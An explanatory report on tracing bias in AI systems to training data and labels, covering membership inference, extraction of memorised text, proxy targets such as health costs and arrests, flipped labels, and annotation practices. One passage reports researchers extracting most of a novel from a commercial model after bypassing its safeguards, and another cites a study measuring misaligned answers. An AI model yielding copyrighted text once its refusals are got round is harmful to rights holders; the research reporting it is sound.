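The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American employment discrimination law, can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint, but it has largely stopped looking for the kind of bias that faulty data would produce. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law. The EEOC's guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms also disappeared. In June 2026 the Justice Department argued in a memorandum that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

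Label bias is seldom intentional. An employer whose reviewers undervalued foreign diplomas may not have meant to exclude anyone, so an agency that pursues only deliberate discrimination would have little reason to ask for the employer's data.

The change removed less enforcement than it might seem to. Even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), although it had filed a brief supporting Mobley. Private plaintiffs can still sue. Some states have said they will continue enforcing disparate-impact liability, and 14 attorneys general declared in September that it remains lawful and enforceable, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

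### Public records and personal access

Public-records laws let anyone ask a government body for documents, as reporters did with a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam. These laws generally do not cover private employers or lenders. A government body that uses a commercial product may not have the vendor's training data, and the US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information from disclosure.

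People can sometimes obtain information about their own cases. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit score was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to release. In the United States, the plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* argue that credit-reporting law covers a company that scores job applicants. If they win, Mills writes, applicants could gain rights to see and correct their profiles. Neither case would give anyone the training set, but if many people compared their records, they might find a shared pattern.

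### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Without legal powers, an investigator can look for traces of the data in the model's behaviour. *Membership inference* asks whether a particular text was in the training data. Training makes a language model better at predicting the texts it learns from, so a text that the model finds unusually easy may be one it has seen. For a text of n tokens, the usual measure is the average loss:

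L = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

If a model gives each token in a forum post a probability of 1/8, its loss on the post is 2.08. If it gives each token in similar posts that it cannot have trained on a probability of 1/10, its loss on those is 2.30. The lower loss on the first post is some evidence that the model trained on it. The comparison is needed because a model can easily predict clichés and simple sentences that were not in its training data. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services reveal only in part or not at all.

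Researchers usually report a test's success as the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several methods on models whose training data is published and found that most barely beat guessing. A large model is trained on most texts only once or a few times, which leaves little trace. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a more powerful method that requires training many other models for comparison, but it still scored below 0.7 under practical conditions.

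Many of the better results in earlier papers came from a flaw in experimental design. Researchers often used older texts as the training examples and texts written after the model's release as the unseen ones. A test could then separate the two sets by differences in dates, names or topics. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple classifiers could separate them better than the published methods did, without using the model. A sound comparison needs unseen texts from the same source and period as the training texts, ideally ones that the developer set aside at random, but outsiders rarely have such texts.

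Weak tests are also unreliable when few of the candidate texts were in the training data. Suppose an investigator checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 were in the training data, with a test that has a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 5%. The test correctly flags 20 posts and wrongly flags 45, so 69% of the posts it flags were not in the training data (its false discovery rate).

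Testing a whole collection of documents is more promising, because small signals add up. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combined several measures over many documents and correctly distinguished training data from unseen data for each part of a large public dataset, with no false positives. This approach also suits investigations of bias, where a model's training on an entire forum might matter but its training on one hostile post hardly does. The method still needs comparable documents that the model has not seen.

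### Extracting memorised text

*Extraction* means getting a model to reproduce its training text. An investigator might supply the opening of a document and check whether the model continues it word for word. A long exact match is much stronger evidence than a low loss that the document was in the training data, because a model is very unlikely to match several paragraphs by chance.

Some commercial models have reproduced nearly whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the first Harry Potter novel from four models released in 2025. They extracted 76.8% of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without needing to bypass any safeguards. They extracted 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

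OpenAI may still have trained GPT-4.1 on the book despite the low figure, because a refusal hides whatever the model remembers. A famous novel is also not typical of training data. Models memorise text best when it appears many times, so extraction mostly recovers widely copied text. A dialect with a few thousand web pages may leave nothing to extract even if the developer used every page. Extraction can therefore prove that a source was in the training data, but not how much of the data came from each group or which groups are missing.

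Extracting training data is even less useful for investigating label bias. A hiring model usually returns only a score, so there is no text to extract. Even if an investigator established that a particular applicant's file was in the training data, they still would not know why the reviewers rejected that applicant.

### Learning from models with open data

A few language models, such as OLMo, Apertus and the older Pythia series, are fully open, so researchers can search their training text for a group or topic and compare what they find with the models' answers.

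In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew large random samples from the data behind OLMo 2 and used a classifier to label each document's political orientation. They also tested the models' stances on policy issues. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones throughout, and the pretraining data contained much more political material than the data used for later tuning. The models' stance on an issue correlated strongly with the predominant stance in the data.

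The correlation would be expected if models absorb opinions from text, but it cannot establish that they do. Annotators who rate answers during later training may hold the views that are common on the web, so a model could pick up the same stance from their ratings. The classifier may also mislabel neutral documents as left-leaning on some issues, which would make the apparent balance of the data wrong on those issues.

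The direct way to show that training data causes a bias is to change the data and train again. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) went back to saved versions of their models and repeated the last part of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender stereotyping in tests. Only the pronouns had changed, so they must have caused the difference.

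In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) traced unequal errors in hate speech detection to political text in the training data. They gave copies of two small models extra training on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media, which generally shifted the models' political positions in the same direction. They then trained the copies to detect hate speech. The left-leaning versions were better at recognising attacks on groups such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning versions were better at recognising attacks on groups such as white people and men. All the copies were trained on the same hate speech labels, so the difference came from the text used in the earlier training.

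A more recent experiment, on AI behavior rather than demographic bias, suggests that later tuning does not fully erase the effects of training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents in which AI behaves well reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later tuning weakened this effect but did not remove it.

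### How far the results carry over to closed models

Together these experiments show that the social content of training text can change a model's behaviour towards groups. Closed language models also learn by predicting text, so the same mechanism should operate in them. The effect may differ in size, however, because the models in these experiments are small by current standards, and leading companies filter their data differently and do far more tuning after pretraining. OLMo 2 leans the same way as its training data, but a closed model with a similar lean did not necessarily get it from similar data.

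Zingg and colleagues point out that even open models have gaps in their records, because other models, which may not be open, often generate part of the published data. Developers of open models do sometimes release versions saved at different stages of training, which lets researchers find when a disparity first appeared.

Open models are most useful to someone investigating a closed model for deciding what to test. If changing one kind of text in an open model's training data produces a particular pattern of errors, an investigator can use paired tests to look for that pattern in the closed model. Finding it would justify asking a regulator or court for the relevant part of the data, which is a much narrower request than asking for all of it. The approach is less helpful for a hiring or credit model, which learns from one organisation's own records, because open web text can't show how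 that organisation's reviewers labelled its applicants.

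## Checking what the model was trained to predict

A model can be biased even if every record it learned from is accurate. A hospital bill may show exactly what a patient's care cost, and a police database may list every arrest correctly. But a developer may use the bill to stand for how ill the patient was, or the arrest to stand for a crime. If that substitution works less well for one group, the model will treat that group differently, and checking the records for mistakes won't show why. Anyone judging a system therefore needs to know what it was trained to predict, which a developer can state in one sentence without publishing any data.

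A recorded outcome can differ from the one that matters because it measures the wrong thing or because the decisions themselves distort it. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a treatment program that raises the cost of a patient's care while improving the patient's health. In later records, the higher cost may make a patient the program helped appear to need more care.

### Health costs as a stand-in for medical need

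American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest of these tools, using the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

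The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the total cost of the patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

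The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, as well as medical records of what happened next, which outsiders rarely get. They could therefore compare Black and White patients who had received the same score. The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

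Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so an accurate forecast of cost understates how ill Black patients are. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot be the reason. The researchers suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach, because of transport or the demands of work and children, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also reduce its use. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

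An auditor who looked only at selection rates would have missed the harm to Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients and would have passed the four-fifths rule. But Black patients were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients, and the disparity appeared only when the researchers compared selection with need.

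"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimated the size of the bias by simulating a fairer selection of patients. The simulation replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill in both groups. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how far the scores were from ranking patients by need, but the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a model can only predict.

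A second experiment tested what a developer could achieve by changing the target. The researchers trained three models the same way, without race as an input, and tested them on patients whose data they had not used in training. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
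|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the program exists to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, because saving money was part of the program's goal and an actuarial society had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the evidence they cite suggests that such programs work mainly by preventing medical crises and do not reduce costs overall. This favours predicting illness, or at least avoidable costs.

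Optum, the algorithm's manufacturer, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The company said that the cost model was one of many elements in choosing patients and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. The hospital's records allow a partial test of this. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band had been picked. The doctors at this hospital therefore corrected very little of the bias.

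The manufacturer also repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

The measure of health can also miss illness, because doctors can record a chronic condition only in patients they see. A group with less access to care may therefore be sicker than its records show, in which case the study understated the disparity. The laboratory results partly protect against this problem, but they exist only for people who were tested.

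An investigator may be able to compare possible targets without much data. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the health-cost case using the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. They trained a small network to compress each group's records and estimated how many examples it needed. If that number differs between high-risk Black and White patients, it suggests that the target selects different kinds of patients from each group. The difference was clear when high risk was defined by total cost, but not statistically significant when it was defined by chronic conditions.

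This screening method is useful, but the researchers already knew which target was at fault. A target could also pass by selecting similar patients in both groups while missing the people who most need help. The method can compare only recorded outcomes.

### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but risk models usually predict another arrest. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing which arrests to count. Rearrests for violent offences are rare, so a developer may not have enough of them to train a model. Counting every arrest for a misdemeanour or felony supplies more examples, but most arrests are for less serious offences, where police have more discretion over whom to arrest.

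In their 2020 study of errors in arrest records, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which White Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs. But Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for these offences. A model trained on these arrests will overstate the difference in drug offending between the groups, even if police recorded every arrest correctly.

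For some violent crimes, arrest data may be biased in the opposite direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. For murder and rape, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates within each state. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates. Most of this difference came from lower arrest rates in jurisdictions where more of the offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes against Black victims, or that Black communities with a history of discriminatory policing may be less willing to cooperate.

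A model trained on arrests for assault could therefore understate the risk from Black offenders relative to White ones. The evidence covers only crimes known to police with one victim and one offender, and the estimated effect of the offender's race changed direction depending on which incidents the researchers included. The evidence is still enough to show that an investigator cannot assume which group an arrest label disadvantages without knowing the offence and the place.

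Unrecorded crime also complicates the best-known dispute about risk scores. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scored defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no later arrest, COMPAS had rated a larger share of Black than White defendants as high risk. Critics answered that unequal error rates do not necessarily indicate racial bias. Such differences arise when groups have different base rates, and in these records Black defendants had a higher rate of rearrest.

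In a 2020 study, Fogliato and colleagues tested whether the gaps would disappear if the groups had reoffended equally often but police had failed to catch some White defendants. They supposed that an extra 12% of White defendants had reoffended without being arrested. Under most assumptions about how COMPAS had scored these hidden reoffenders, the gaps grew.

The reason lies in two error rates. COMPAS wrongly flagged 23% of the White defendants who had no new arrest, and it missed 48% of those who did. Both figures put White defendants at an advantage over Black defendants. Now count the hidden reoffenders as people who reoffended:

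- If COMPAS had flagged more than 23% of them, its false positive rate for White defendants falls, so that gap widens.
- If it had flagged fewer than 52% of them, the share of White reoffenders it missed rises, so that gap widens.

Every possible percentage meets at least one of these conditions, and anything between 23% and 52% meets both. The calculation assumes for simplicity that police arrested nobody wrongly and that Black defendants' records were complete. Under those assumptions, it undermines the idea that equal reoffending rates would make the score fair.

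### When an extra input makes predictions worse

A developer who cannot replace a proxy label can still choose which inputs to use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that an extra input can improve predictions of the proxy label while worsening predictions of the true outcome. The usual advice to include every available input, on the theory that training will give useless ones little weight, can therefore fail.

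Two hypothetical people have two arrests each. One lives where half of all offences lead to arrest, so the record suggests about four offences. The other lives where a quarter do, so the same record suggests about eight. In this example, the average is six offences in both neighbourhoods, and a person's future behaviour tends to fall halfway between that average and their own past.

| | Heavily policed neighbourhood | Lightly policed neighbourhood |
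|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Share of offences that lead to arrest | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Estimated past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Expected future offences | 5 | 7 |
| Expected future arrests | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will give the first person a higher score. That is correct as a forecast of arrests, but a judge who reads the score as a risk of crime will rank the two people in the wrong order, because the second person is expected to commit more offences. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score, which is imprecise but does not reverse the order.

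The general result can be put in one line. Let X be the inputs already in the model and Z the extra one. Among people with the same X, let V be the average variance that Z adds to the predictions, and let C be the average covariance between those predictions and the true outcome. Adding Z changes the mean squared error, measured against the true outcome, by

V − 2C

If the model learns from the true outcome, C equals V and the extra input lowers the error by V, which is why more information normally helps. With a proxy label, C can be smaller than V, and the extra input raises the error whenever C is less than half of V, as it always is when C is zero or negative. For a single input with a linear effect, C is negative when the input's correlations with the proxy label and with the true outcome have opposite signs among otherwise similar people. In the example, V is 0.14 and C is −0.375, so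 adding the neighbourhood raises the error by 0.89.

A developer can calculate an input's correlation with the proxy label from the training data, but estimating its correlation with the true outcome usually requires an assumption. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. Because they could not observe crimes, they simulated future offending under different assumptions about its relationship to neighbourhood. Leaving out neighbourhood gave better predictions of crime if, among people with the same age and number of past arrests, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend. Including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was right.

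Health data allow a firmer test because they include a measure of need. The same researchers used a synthetic version of the health-cost study's data, made to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. The first had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the second had only the 128 that described current health. The second model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the program had. It also selected more Black patients. So a developer who has only cost as a target can still reduce the harm by leaving out inputs that predict spending better than illness.

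*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These aren't relevant to predicting strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may perform differently for people who use little.

Accounting for bias in the labels can work better than leaving out an input. In the United States, about 29% of uninsured people with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, found that adding insurance status to a model trained on diagnoses made its predictions of diabetes worse. They then built the diagnosis gap into the model by assuming that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before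 a doctor diagnoses them. This version, which also used insurance status, predicted diabetes better than both earlier models and almost as well as a model trained on the true outcomes.

The correction depended on published estimates of how many cases doctors miss in each group. No comparable figures exist for crime. Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude that any prediction of crime from arrests depends on prior assumptions about crime. Their method at least requires developers to state those assumptions and lets others vary them.

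### Wrong labels compared with missing people

Wrong labels may be a greater danger than missing data, which people often suspect when a model works badly for a group. Ceccon and colleagues, whose experiments with flipped labels appeared earlier, also measured the effect of removing a group's examples. They used seven datasets and compared two pairs of groups in one of them. In one set of experiments, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In the other, they kept everyone but changed the same percentages of the group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

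The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The last column shows the strength of the proxy features, measured as the chance that a model using the other inputs ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Data and groups | Unchanged | 80% of group removed | All removed | 20% of labels flipped | All flipped | Proxy strength |
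|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), men and women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income (Adult), married and unmarried | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), White and Black | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rates, White and other | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, White and other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
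| Credit, over 25 and younger | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing 80% of women from the income data barely changed the gap. Removing all of them widened it only as much as flipping 20% of women's positive labels did. In most of the other datasets, even removing a group entirely made little difference. A model can apparently learn from men how education and working hours relate to income, and apply much of that to women.

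The researchers also combined the two kinds of damage. When they flipped 20% of positive labels, leaving out the disadvantaged group entirely gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. They conclude that adding people from such a group without checking their labels can do more harm than good. This is their weakest result, because in five of those six comparisons the average improvement was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

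The last column supports the earlier explanation that wrong labels widen the gap most where proxy features reveal who belongs to the group. The four comparisons with the strongest proxies had the largest gaps after the researchers flipped all the labels.

The researchers tested this explanation by removing the inputs most closely correlated with group membership, one at a time. Wrong labels then had less effect on the gap, particularly in the income data. In a separate test on unaltered labels, removing the strongest proxy for marital status sharply reduced the disparity in predicted income, but the same step hardly changed the employment results. Removing a proxy also removes any relevant information it contains. Occupation, for example, may indicate a person's sex, but it also helps to predict income.

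### How far the comparison can be trusted

Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased", which they define in a footnote as only a random sample of the original dataset. The test labels for reoffending come from a record that may miss crimes by some people more than others. For the chest X-rays, software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding errors to the labels, but cannot show how much bias the original labels contained. The gap of 0.17 in the unchanged COMPAS data could be larger or smaller if measured against a true record of offending.

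The two kinds of damage are also hard to compare. Flipping 20% of labels did more harm than removing 80% of a group, but nobody knows how often real datasets have either problem. The researchers flipped labels at random, always against the same group. Real errors may cluster in certain kinds of cases, and some may favour the disadvantaged group.

Representation probably matters more for some kinds of data than for others. Five of the seven datasets were tables of facts, and none contained faces or speech. A face recognition system has to distinguish individual members of a group from one another, and training on faces from other groups may not be enough to teach it that. A speech recogniser needs to learn how a dialect sounds. Even in the X-ray data, removing only 20% of the women significantly widened the gap, from 0.01 to 0.04. The skin results are a weak test because people with dark skin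 made up just 14% of that dataset before any were removed, so the model may have learned too little about them for the removal to make much difference.

Gulamali and colleagues provide evidence that more data can help with images. They used their method to decide which patients' chest X-rays to add to a training set. Choosing them this way reduced the difference in accuracy between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. They measured accuracy differently and studied race and insurance rather than sex, so their results do not directly contradict the small effect in the table. But the results are a good reason not to apply Ceccon and colleagues' finding to medical images in general.

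Ceccon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the finding as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled examples from a disadvantaged group mainly for testing a model rather than training it. They also advise developers to look for several possible targets and compare them, the method that exposed the problem with health costs.

One paper proposes a statistic for detecting label bias when no better labels exist. It compares how reliably a model can separate positive from negative examples in each group. Randomly flipping a group's labels makes them harder to predict, so the statistic rose in nearly every dataset as the researchers flipped more labels, although it barely changed for COMPAS. It would not detect the bias of reviewers who consistently passed over applicants with foreign diplomas, because a model would find both groups' labels equally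 easy to predict. To find that bias, an investigator would have to learn how the reviewers chose their labels.

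## Checking who labelled the data and on what instructions

To learn how annotators chose their labels, an investigator has to follow the labelling project from start to finish. An engineer or client defines the categories and writes the labelling instructions. Someone then recruits annotators, merges their conflicting answers into one label and rejects work that looks careless. A wrong assumption at any of these steps can end up in the labels and so in the model.

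| Step | Assumption the labels can pass on |
|---|---|
| Defining the categories | Every item fits a category, and an annotator can tell which |
| Writing the instructions | Describing an item is the same as judging it |
| Recruiting annotators | Any careful person would give the same answer |
| Settling disagreements | The majority is right |
| Rejecting work | An annotator who contradicts the answer key is careless |

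### Defining the categories

Annotators usually have to use categories that someone else wrote. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures, released from 2009 onwards, that researchers have used to train and test many image-recognition models. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), co-written by two of ImageNet's creators, describes how the project worked. The creators took 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning, and collected pictures for each one from search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to click on every picture that contained the thing named.

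Of these categories, 2,832 described people. Some were slurs, and others, such as "debtor" and "snob", named things that a photograph can't show. The creators had removed the terms marked as offensive in WordNet, but many other offensive terms remained. The workers only had to match pictures to a category, so even a worker who followed the instructions perfectly could help train a model to label people as snobs from their photographs.

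In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew public attention to these labels with ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied them to visitors' photographs. The ImageNet team had already disabled downloads of the full dataset that January while it studied the problem. Twelve graduate students went through the categories for people and flagged 1,593 as unsafe. The Art Newspaper (2019) reports that 438 of these were offensive in any context and 1,155 could be, depending on how someone used them. Crowdworkers then rated how easily each of the other 1,239 categories brought an image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 158 averaged 4 or more.

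Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons why workers confirmed pictures for categories that can't be seen in a picture. People tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows something, and search engines return the most distinctive pictures. A search for "Bahamian", for example, finds people in traditional costume, so a model trained on the results learns a stereotype. A model can learn such stereotypes and still be highly accurate. When the researchers trained one on 143 of the safe categories, it recognised "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) 89% of the time, because many of the pictures showed old artefacts.

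ImageNet (2021) announced in March 2021 that it had removed the unsafe and non-visual categories, but many developers kept using older copies. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, checked 65 downloadable models trained on versions of the full dataset. Only one used the cleaned version, although 20 were trained after its release. The cleaned version also has faults. It still contains 25,593 pictures from the older version under different labels, and its category "rapper" contains only Black men.

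The damage was probably smaller than you would expect from these numbers, because much research uses a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Nobody knows how many commercial systems were trained on the full set.

### Writing the instructions

A company that wants a model to find violations of a rule could ask annotators whether each item breaks the rule. Or it could ask them only what the item contains and let software apply the rule to their answers, which looks more objective. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether the two methods give the same labels. They wrote four rules, and an item broke a rule if it had any one of that rule's three features.

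| Task | Features that broke the rule | Extra violations when annotators only described |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing for an office or school | High skin exposure; text or pictures on the clothes; short shorts or skirt | Less than 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; much fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
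| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, gender or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Less than 8 points |

Each task had 2,000 pictures or comments. For every item, 20 people were told only the three features, not the rule, and said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons. In all four tasks, the answers about features produced more violations than the answers about the rule. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8% of the items in the meal task and 3.5% of those in the comment task.

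Part of the gap could arise because three questions give an annotator three chances to say "yes". Someone who wrongly says "yes" to 5% of such questions would report a violation in 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of the items that have none. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the people who only described the items also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. The gap also persisted when the researchers told them the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school.

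The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's judgements of new items. In all four tasks, the models trained on descriptions were less accurate and had a higher false positive rate, so they gave harsher verdicts than people did. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

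Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators judging whether a rule was broken give the benefit of the doubt, because a wrong verdict may harm someone. On this view, these annotators set a higher decision threshold because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed violation. An annotator who is only describing a skirt has no reason to treat the two mistakes differently.

A model that is too harsh on everyone does not necessarily create a disparity between groups. In a preliminary check, training on descriptions raised the predicted rate of violations by nearly the same amount for comments that mentioned men (13.5 points) and comments that mentioned women (14.6 points). A larger disparity could arise where one group has more borderline cases, since most of the disagreement concerned those. A dress code that bans short skirts would be an obvious case to test.

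Instructions can also leave too much open. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes that work on automated driving. The experts described 18 recurring problems, including ambiguous instructions, too little guidance and annotators who did not know the purpose of their work. One expert recalled uncertainty about whether to mark a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. If the instructions do not cover such a case, the label depends on which annotator gets the picture.

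### Hate-speech labels and African American English

Social media companies use models to find abusive posts, and researchers have built public datasets for training them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined how two of these datasets treat African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. A program used the words of each tweet to estimate how likely the tweet was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the first dataset at 0.42 and with "abusive" in the second at 0.35.

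The researchers trained a model on each dataset. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first model wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white Americans. In the second dataset, the corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. On a separate collection of tweets whose authors had reported their race, the first model labelled tweets by Black authors offensive about 1.5 times as often as those by white authors. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in all five datasets they tested.

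These results alone do not prove that the annotators were wrong. The tweets in the first dataset came from a search that began with 1,000 terms from a hate speech database. Some of these words are insults in one dialect and friendly in another, so the search may have picked up an unusual sample of tweets in African American English.

An experiment by Sap and colleagues provides better evidence that the instructions contributed. They had five annotators rate each of 1,351 tweets under each of three sets of instructions. In the first, they gave annotators only the text. In the second, they also gave the tweet's likely dialect, and in the third, they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. Annotators said whether each tweet could offend anyone, and the researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For tweets in African American English, the average score was 0.55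 with the text alone and 0.44 under each of the other two sets of instructions.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, takes this as a sign that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the tweets. That seems right, but the lower ratings are not necessarily correct. Some annotators may have understood the tweets better once they knew the dialect, while others may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

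### Recruiting the annotators

If annotators' views shape the labels, a developer could try to recruit a more suitable group. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The higher annotators scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found posts that expressed prejudice against Black people. The correlation was −0.57, so about a third of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation) was associated with these beliefs.

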